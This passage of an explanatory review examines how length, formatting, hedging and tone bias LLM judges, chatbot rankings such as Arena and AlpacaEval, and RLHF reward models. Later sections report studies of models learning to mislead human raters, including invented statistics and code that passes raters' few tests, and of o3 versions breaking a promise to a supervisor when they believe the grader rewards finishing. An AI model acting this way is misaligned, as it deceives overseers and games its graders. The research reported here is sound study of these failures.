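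In most cases, a decision model's probability helps identify verdicts that an edit could change. Across most of the tests, edits changed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9, so a person could review only the close calls. This doesn't work for an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, which also changed confident verdicts. Better calibration wasn't associated with less bias, which makes sense because calibration on unedited pairs doesn't measure how edits affect a model's verdicts.

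### Why studies disagree about length

Two other audits from 2026 reached different conclusions about length. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded copy of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so the ideal verdict was a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench pairs and measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Their 21 judges include all five of Soumik's, so the results for those five can be compared directly.

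| Judge | Preference for the expanded copy | Correlation on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The first column suggests that whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers depends on its model family, though Claude's preference for shorter ones amounts to only six pairs in 50 and could be chance. In the second column, length seems to make no difference to any judge. Since the judges are the same, the difference between the columns must come from the pairs, the instructions or the measure.

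The way length bias is measured could greatly affect the result. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may contain more useful detail or more padding. Suppose that in 50 pairs the extra length is detail and the longer answer wins 70% of the time, while in another 50 it is padding and the longer answer wins 30% of the time. Overall, the longer answer wins half the time and the correlation is about zero, even though the judge reacts to length in both groups. Comparing an answer with an expanded copy that adds no useful detail isolates the judge's reaction to padding.

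The correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would often produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, but all 21 judges are below 0.011. Judges that agree on many pairs would have similar correlations, but probably not this similar. An error in combining the two orders could produce such values, because a real preference would cancel out if some verdicts were paired with the wrong sign of the length difference. Checking the raw verdicts would reveal any such error. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising, since they used one set of instructions and switched off or limited the models' reasoning.

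Soumik's audit and the tests by Lukassen and colleagues also differ in the pairs they used. A slight preference for length can decide the verdict when two answers have the same content, but it may not show when one answer is clearly better, because padding would have to outweigh that difference. The better answer's advantage in those pairs was also its clarity, which padding tends to reduce.

The effect of added length also depends on which model is judging. On the same pairs and with the same instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated padded answers higher, the newer judges rated them lower, and padding hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o is the only judge that all three studies tested, and it was close to neutral in each. The other judges can't be compared as directly across studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated expanded copies higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated padded answers lower, but they are different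 models and judged different pairs.

A judge can also be right to prefer complete answers over shortened ones and still favor padded answers. Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. Someone who tested a judge only on shortened answers would conclude that its preference for length was justified.

Formatting also swayed four of these five judges. When they compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (with headings, bullet points and similar features), the four judges' preference for markdown was between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o's was +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human raters chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two raters are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is wide enough to justify giving both answers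 the same formatting before a model judges them.

### Hedged and assertive answers

Removing extra formatting still leaves words that signal confidence or doubt, such as "definitely" and "I think". A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, known as EMBER, tested how judges respond to such words. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, model judges penalised answers that expressed uncertainty, while people didn't. Asked to compare two answers about Australia's capital, a judge with this bias might choose "It's Sydney" over the correct "I think it's Canberra".

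Tapwal and colleagues tested the opposite change by making one of two equivalent summaries more assertive without altering its facts. Judges that went straight to a verdict moved 4 to 11 points towards the assertive summary, and those that considered criteria first moved 8 to 14. Fixing the evidence beforehand kept the shift to at most 2 points. The judges were small models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers report no margins of error. Larger judges may react differently, and the 2026 rerun of CALM didn't include hedges or assurances.

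Someone comparing answers for correctness can remove "I think" and "definitely" from both, but should leave words that change the claim, such as "roughly" before a number. They should score the hedges separately, across many answers.

### Style in the judging of research ideas

The same problem arises when no one knows the right answer yet. Ji and colleagues took 600 research ideas from published papers and had an AI model write 15 versions of each, including verbose and overconfident ones. They measured how often judges gave the higher score to the version with more substance.

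The judges scored the version with better content or logic higher in only 50.4% of cases. An equal score counts as a failure, so this low figure may reflect frequent ties rather than guessing. The judges scored a strong idea in plain language higher than a weak idea in impressive language 55.4% of the time.

The researchers also trained a small model to identify each text's style and warn the judge about it. With these warnings, the two figures rose to 75.9% and 89.9%. The judges' sensitivity to style changed much less, falling from 0.566 to 0.501. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising better ideas rather than from scoring the same idea consistently across styles.

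The sensitivity figure is the average difference between the score for each styled version and the score for a simple paraphrase. Unlike the excess, it doesn't subtract the differences that would appear if the judge scored the same text twice. A judge whose scores vary at random would seem sensitive to style, so some of the remaining 0.501 could be noise. Scoring each paraphrase twice would show how much of it is noise.

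## Correcting a ranking for length and formatting

A ranking of chatbots combines thousands of such verdicts, which largely cancels out opposing preferences among judges but not a preference that most of them share. When most judges favour long answers, a model that habitually writes them can rank above a more accurate one.

The best-known ranking of chatbots comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names.

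### From votes to a ranking

Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each chatbot a strength, β, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters:

P(left wins) = sigmoid(β of left − β of right)

sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give sigmoid(0), which is 50%. A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

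Suppose model A wins 75% of the votes against model B, and B wins 60% against model C. The odds are 3 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C with odds of 4.5, or 82% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. If C usually beat A instead, no set of strengths could fit all the votes, and a single ranking would hide the conflict.

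The curve is the same as in the Elo formula that Wu and Aji used to rate their flawed answers, but the scale is different, with one unit of β equal to about 174 Elo points. Traditional Elo ratings change after every match, and Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these ratings never converge to a model's true strength. Fitting all the votes together gives an estimate that does converge, provided that the model's strength is fixed.

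Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. The site shows new and leading models more often than others, and weights the votes to correct for this.

### Adding style to the calculation

Another advantage of Bradley-Terry, according to Arena's *FAQ*, is that it is easy to extend with other features. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started the site, used this to introduce *style control*:

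P(left wins) = sigmoid(Xβ + Zγ)

As before, Xβ is the difference between the two strengths. Z contains the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains a coefficient for how strongly each style feature affects votes. The calculation estimates β and γ together, and the corrected ranking uses only β.

LMSYS chose four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of markdown headings, bold passages and lists. For each one, it divides the difference between the answers by their sum:

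length feature = (left length − right length) ÷ (left length + right length)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes the feature depend on the answers' relative lengths. A pair of answers with 520 and 500 tokens gets a value of 0.02, while a pair with 40 and 20 tokens gets 0.33, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Suppose two equally strong models write 600 and 300 tokens, and the coefficient for length is 0.9, an invented figure. The feature is 300 ÷ 900, or 0.33, so the longer answer wins with a probability of sigmoid(0.9 × 0.33), or about 57%. (LMSYS also rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable, which this example leaves out.)

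Now suppose one of these models writes the 600-token answer in 90% of their meetings, and the other does in the remaining 10%. The first model will win 56% of the votes, and plain Bradley-Terry will rate it about 42 Elo points higher. With the length term, the two models get equal ratings. The remaining 10% of meetings make this correction possible because they show that the first model loses its advantage when it writes the shorter answer. Votes on other pairs of models also help, since Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models.

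### What the correction changed in 2024

Length had the largest coefficient in the 2024 votes, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. Correcting for formatting alone would therefore have counted some of the effect of length as an effect of lists.

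These are some of the changes in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models had shared 6th place, and the full correction spread them from 4th to 18th. Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and moved only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

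Ranks can make such changes look larger than they are, because a small change in score can move a model past several others with similar scores. LMArena gives each score a margin of error and uses these margins to report ties.

### What Arena corrects for in 2026

Style control began as an experiment, but Arena now publishes rankings with and without it for four of its ten categories: text, questions about images, web search and documents. The other six, which cover web development and image and video generation, have no style-controlled rankings.

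The corrected ranking seems to be the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) doesn't state this directly, but an August 2025 entry lists the uncorrected Bradley-Terry ranking as the new default for web search, on the grounds that style has different effects there than in ordinary chat. This exception would make little sense if the uncorrected ranking were already the default everywhere. Because style's effects differ, a coefficient estimated from one kind of question may be wrong for another.

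The log has covered changes of method since July 2025 and lists none to the style features, so they are probably still length, headings, bold text and lists. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases unrelated to style. The site had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates a coefficient for each bias in the same way.

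### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The same idea works when a model replaces the voters as judge. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, a chatbot answers 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ask what that win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

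They first fit a regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + question term)

length term = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of length differences)

The model term is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and the question term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a difference of three gives 0.995.

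The second step is to set the length term to zero, predict the result for each request again, and average the predictions. If we ignore the question term, a chatbot with a model term of −0.2 and a length term of +0.5 beats the baseline sigmoid(0.3), or 57%, of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to sigmoid(−0.2), or 45%, which puts it behind the baseline.

To test how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues told the same models either to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

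| Model | Original score, concise | Original score, detailed | Corrected score, concise | Corrected score, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the two prompts shrank from 41 points to 10. For Claude 2.1 it shrank only from 15 points to 12, and for the older GPT-4 from 14 to 12, though the corrected scores are higher, so these gaps are proportionally smaller. The correction may be too weak for these two models, or their concise answers may have left out something useful.

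The corrected scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, as the rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena had no style control at the time, so the corrected scores came closer to what people prefer, including any preference for length. The closer agreement isn't evidence that the corrected scores measure correctness better.

A correction can create new ways to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts nearly all of a chatbot's answers to a few characters, but leaves alone those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The answers now lose exactly when they are short, so a simple regression attributes all the losses to length and predicts excellent results at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the original score was 3.7%, but the corrected score was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length effect φ small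 unless the evidence for it is strong, which lowered the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another way to correct for length is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval request, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. An answer of 350 words is then compared with the reference of 200 to 400 words.

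They tested this with answers that GPT-4 wrote under three instructions. The third, "Quality Enhancement", was to write a richly detailed, relevant and logical answer. The table gives the share of comparisons these answers won.

| Instruction | People, original references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | GPT-4 as judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
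| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge came within about a point of the human verdicts. Hu and colleagues also found gaps of 7 to 24 points between the first and second columns, and concluded that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

That comparison seems unfair to Dubois and colleagues, because their method estimates what would happen at equal length, whereas the people in the first column compared answers of different lengths. The third column is a better test, and the gaps there are only 6, 2 and 10 points. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the matched references are different texts.

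Matching answers by length has its own weaknesses. A 200-word band can pair a 30-word answer with a 190-word one, which may be why concise answers still won only 30% of the time. Matching can also hide padding. If a chatbot takes 900 words to name Australia's capital, its answer is compared only with others of 800 to 1,000 words, which must be padded too. A user would prefer "Canberra", but the comparison includes no short answers.

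Hu and colleagues also propose an explanation for why judges favor longer answers. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, and usually grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader couldn't have predicted from the question.

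Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Asking for more detail raised both the amount of information in the answer and its win rate, so the judge seems to reward extra information rather than the number of words.

But information in this sense doesn't have to be true or relevant. The false claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% adds as much entropy as a true figure would. In this scheme, the falsehood is supposed to lower desirability, but it does so only if the judge notices it.

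### Does the correction remove merit?

Style control relies on votes about answers whose lengths were not randomly assigned. A long answer may win because people like length or because it contains more of what they need, and the regression combines both effects in its coefficient for length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

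Suppose someone asks which medicines to avoid with a new prescription. One chatbot correctly lists six in 600 tokens, and another correctly lists three in 300. If voters choose the longer answer for the three extra medicines, the correction still counts that answer's advantage as style. With the invented coefficient of 0.9, a chatbot that always wrote twice as much as its opponents would lose about 52 Elo points to the correction, however useful the extra text was.

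The results for the "Quality Enhancement" prompt may be an example of this. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gave those answers 49.4%, as if the prompt had only made them longer. But people preferred them to references in the same length band 58.9% of the time, so some of the improvement was probably real.

The correction can also remove too little. If padded answers are wrong more often and voters sometimes notice, long answers will lose some votes for their errors. The estimated coefficient will then be smaller than the voters' actual preference for length.

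Dubois and colleagues call length an unwanted *mediator*, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict. Comparing answers at equal length is fair if length is only a matter of presentation. But choosing a suitable length is part of answering well, and such a comparison gives a chatbot no credit for answering in one word when one word is enough. LMSYS concedes that deciding what to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation.

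Arena could settle some of this with a randomised trial that showed some voters a model's original answer and others a padded copy, like those Soumik gave to model judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown.

### What the correction leaves in

A regression can correct only for features that someone has measured. In 2025, Arena tested two more features, the number of emojis and tone. An AI model sorted tone into five levels from "very negative" to "very positive", and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena corrected for emojis and tone as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The earlier correction had therefore left some effects of style in the scores.

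Tone isn't purely style either. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. If so, correcting for tone would penalise a model for following instructions.

None of these features measures expressed confidence. If a chatbot wins votes by saying "definitely" instead of "I think", the correction does not adjust for that advantage unless the confident wording also makes the answer longer or more cheerful.

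The most serious limit is that a corrected ranking still measures which answers voters prefer, rather than which are correct. Suppose two chatbots write answers of the same length, format and tone, but one gives false dates in a fifth of its answers and voters never check dates. The votes will split evenly, and no style term can reveal the difference. Wu and Aji's crowd workers were in a similar position, since they often missed even major errors.

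### Why publish both rankings

LMSYS presented style control as a way to see the effects of style and content separately, and Arena still publishes both versions of the ranking. Supporting the correction doesn't require claiming that the corrected ranking is the true one. Someone who enjoys long, well-formatted answers can use the original. Anyone choosing a chatbot for short factual answers has reason to look more closely at a model that falls from 6th to 18th after the correction, as Grok-2 mini did.

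This reply answers the objection about merit fairly well, because the original ranking keeps whatever the correction removes. It doesn't help with errors that voters miss, since those affect both versions. It also leaves the choice of features to whoever runs the site. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly that users inherit other people's decisions about which data to include and how to combine them, although the users' needs may be quite different.

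LMArena has released the software behind its rankings, along with some of the votes and an example of style control. A researcher could extend that example to control for confident wording, by counting words such as "definitely" and "certainly", and see which models fall in the ranking.

### Do preferred models know more?

To check whether a preference ranking reflects substance, researchers have to compare it with tests that have known answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in two ways in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They first checked how closely four existing rankings of eight leading models agreed. HELM and LiveBench use questions with known answers, Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto uses a model judge on 500 questions.

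| Pair of rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench (both with known answers) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena (both preferences) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

Rankings of the same type agree more than rankings of different types. But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the order of the rows could easily change with other models.

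Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items. They used it to test many versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that differed only in their later training. Six of these versions form three pairs, and the second in each pair had an extra round of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model towards the kind of answer that judges prefer.

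| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The model judge ranked the plain Tulu version last, although that version scored best on world knowledge and second best on both instruction following and safety. Magpie with DPO, which the judge ranked first, came fifth of six on both world knowledge and instruction following. Adding DPO raised the judge's score in all three pairs and lowered world knowledge by one to two points. Safety improved slightly in two pairs and by five points in the third, while the changes in instruction following were small enough to be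 due to chance.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was rewarding length and tone more than factual accuracy. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the Magpie version trained with DPO and had a model judge score it again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

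These results come from small models and a single preference test, and the researchers warn against assuming that every model judge behaves the same way. Tests with known answers also don't measure some things that users reasonably want, such as a clear explanation, so a model can deserve a higher rank for preference than for knowledge. The judge's scores were not corrected for length. Penalising length might have moved the plain Tulu version up from last place, but the comparison would have to be repeated to find out how far.

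## Keeping length and tone out of the reward when judgements train a model

A judge's preference for long answers can put a chatbot too high in a ranking. If a developer uses the same judgements to train a chatbot, the preference also changes how the chatbot writes.

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. Raters or a model judge choose the better of two answers.
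2. The developer trains a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, to predict these choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each chatbot.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs because it was often more complete. A reward model can predict many of those choices from length alone, which is easier to learn than completeness. It then gives longer answers higher scores, so the chatbot can raise its score by lengthening an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

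### How training makes a sure tone uninformative

Suppose a chatbot sounds sure on 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so a sure tone has a likelihood ratio of 2. The reward model adds the same bonus for a sure tone whether the answer is right or wrong. In this simple case, the chatbot gets the best balance of reward and drift penalty by multiplying the odds of a sure tone by the same number everywhere:

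new odds = old odds × e^(bonus ÷ strength of the drift penalty)

| Odds multiplied by | Right answers that sound sure | Wrong answers that sound sure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 60% | 30% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 94% | 81% | 1.16 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 1.02 |

The few remaining hedges are better evidence of error, with a ratio of 0.29 in the last row compared with 0.57 before training. But about 98% of wrong answers now have no hedge, and the AUC for tone has fallen from 0.65 to 0.51.

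Some real chatbots resemble the third row. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Right answers were therefore 1.18 times as likely as wrong ones to be unhedged (a ratio of 88.9% to 75.3%). These figures don't show that training on preferences caused the pattern.

### What reward models have learned to like

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length through the whole process of training a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. The preferences came from human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and artificial conversations (RLCD).

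| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their judgements tracked length most closely. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. The few strong predictions these models made tended to favour the longer answer, including the predictions that were wrong.

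The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Answers from the model trained this way beat the untrained model's answers in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With normal training, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

Length can't fully explain the results, though the judges in these comparisons were language models and may have favored longer answers. Picking the longest of eight drafts from the untrained WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length formula did, but these won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model added description instead.

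In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer. Chatbots trained with human feedback also gave themselves mostly high scores, while the same models used more of the scale before that training.

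More recent reward models are still biased by length and tone, although some now prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

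One test of length used school mathematics problems. Reward models chose between a wrong answer and a right one, which was either about 170 words long or expanded to about 480. An older model did no better than chance when the right answer was shorter, but usually chose it when it was expanded. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was long, so a short wrong answer could beat it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A small model wrote the expanded answers and may have added mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

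The direction still varies. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's scores rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.34.

A reward model can favour a feature that human raters don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. On average, the correlation between these five features and human choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. The preferences used for training partly explain the difference. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

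Vagueness is the most worrying of the five for correctness. "Exercise supports health" is harder to refute than a specific claim about its effect on blood pressure, so a chatbot that learns to be vague makes fewer checkable errors without any gain in knowledge.

### Does training make errors more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people miss more of a model's errors after the model has had this kind of training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Raters had access to the story and three minutes to judge the answer. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. In the other task, students had ten minutes to test a program.

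| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In one wrong answer about academic publishing, the trained model invented statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that raters wrote.

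The story results need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't judge correctness, so training could improve little except how persuasively the model argued.

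Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with whole stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but that pattern didn't return. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two versions. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

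Wen's figures are therefore better evidence about the extreme case, where the reward can't depend on the truth, and a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. Something similar to the extreme case could happen whenever raters judge answers they can't check.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

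| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions were also more likely to use whichever coding style they believed the grader preferred, such as double quotes. These versions had no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently. None of the tests measured the length or confidence of written answers.

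If the pattern does extend to tone, a corrected reward might teach a model to hedge only when it expects a grader that rewards hedging. A test with the same grader wouldn't reveal this, because a model that hedges because it is uncertain would look identical. Comparing two copies of the model, one led to believe that the grader rewards hedging and the other that it penalizes hedging, could show which kind of hedging the model learned.

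### Scoring that gives nothing for "I don't know"

A reward can encourage bluffing even if every judgement of correctness is accurate. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so it beats saying "I don't know". In the paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang prove that declining to answer is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

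Errors have to cost something to change this. If a wrong answer loses c points and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right breaks even on average when c = p ÷ (1 − p). For a 20% guess, the break-even penalty is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter of a point. The American SAT exam used to deduct that amount for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so random guessing gained nothing on average.

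To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, a test must deduct 1 point per wrong answer for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which would set the threshold at 67%.) Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question, because a model needs the penalty for an error to choose sensibly between guessing and declining.

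Nine of the ten popular tests examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer containing false claims. Current models guess at very different rates, which suggests that developers have some control over guessing.

A penalty works only as well as the model estimates its own chances of being right. A model that puts its chances at 90% but is right half the time will keep answering and keep losing points. The penalty affects only whether the model answers. With a threshold of 75%, the model can give the same unqualified answer, "Canberra", at 76% confidence and at 99%.

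### Correcting the reward for length

The simplest remedy for long answers is to subtract points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward didn't rise. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the penalised model won 44% of comparisons with the normally trained one. The untrained model won 37%, so the penalty removed part of the improvement from training, at least as judged by language models.

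The right strength for a length correction is hard to find. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a model trained on mathematics with rewards from a scorer that favoured short answers. The researchers applied a correction at four strengths, from none to full, and answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34% respectively. They point out that neither shorter nor longer answers were inherently more correct, and that the model was exploiting whatever link remained between length and reward.

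Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers. They average these numbers over long right answers and over short right answers, and take the difference as the direction for length, p. They scale p to a length of 1 and remove that direction from each answer's representation h before scoring it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The correction narrowed the gap between short and long right answers without reducing accuracy on ordinary answers. The same method worked for hedges. After the correction, the reward models preferred unhedged answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where they had not. The method worked less well for flattery and for a preference for particular models' writing. Fein and colleagues warn that such features tend to occur together in preference data, so removing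 one may shift the bias to another.

### Training pairs that separate style from substance

Developers can also change the preferences before the reward model learns from them. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons against answers from a normally trained model. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model trained on all the pairs may have learned little except length.

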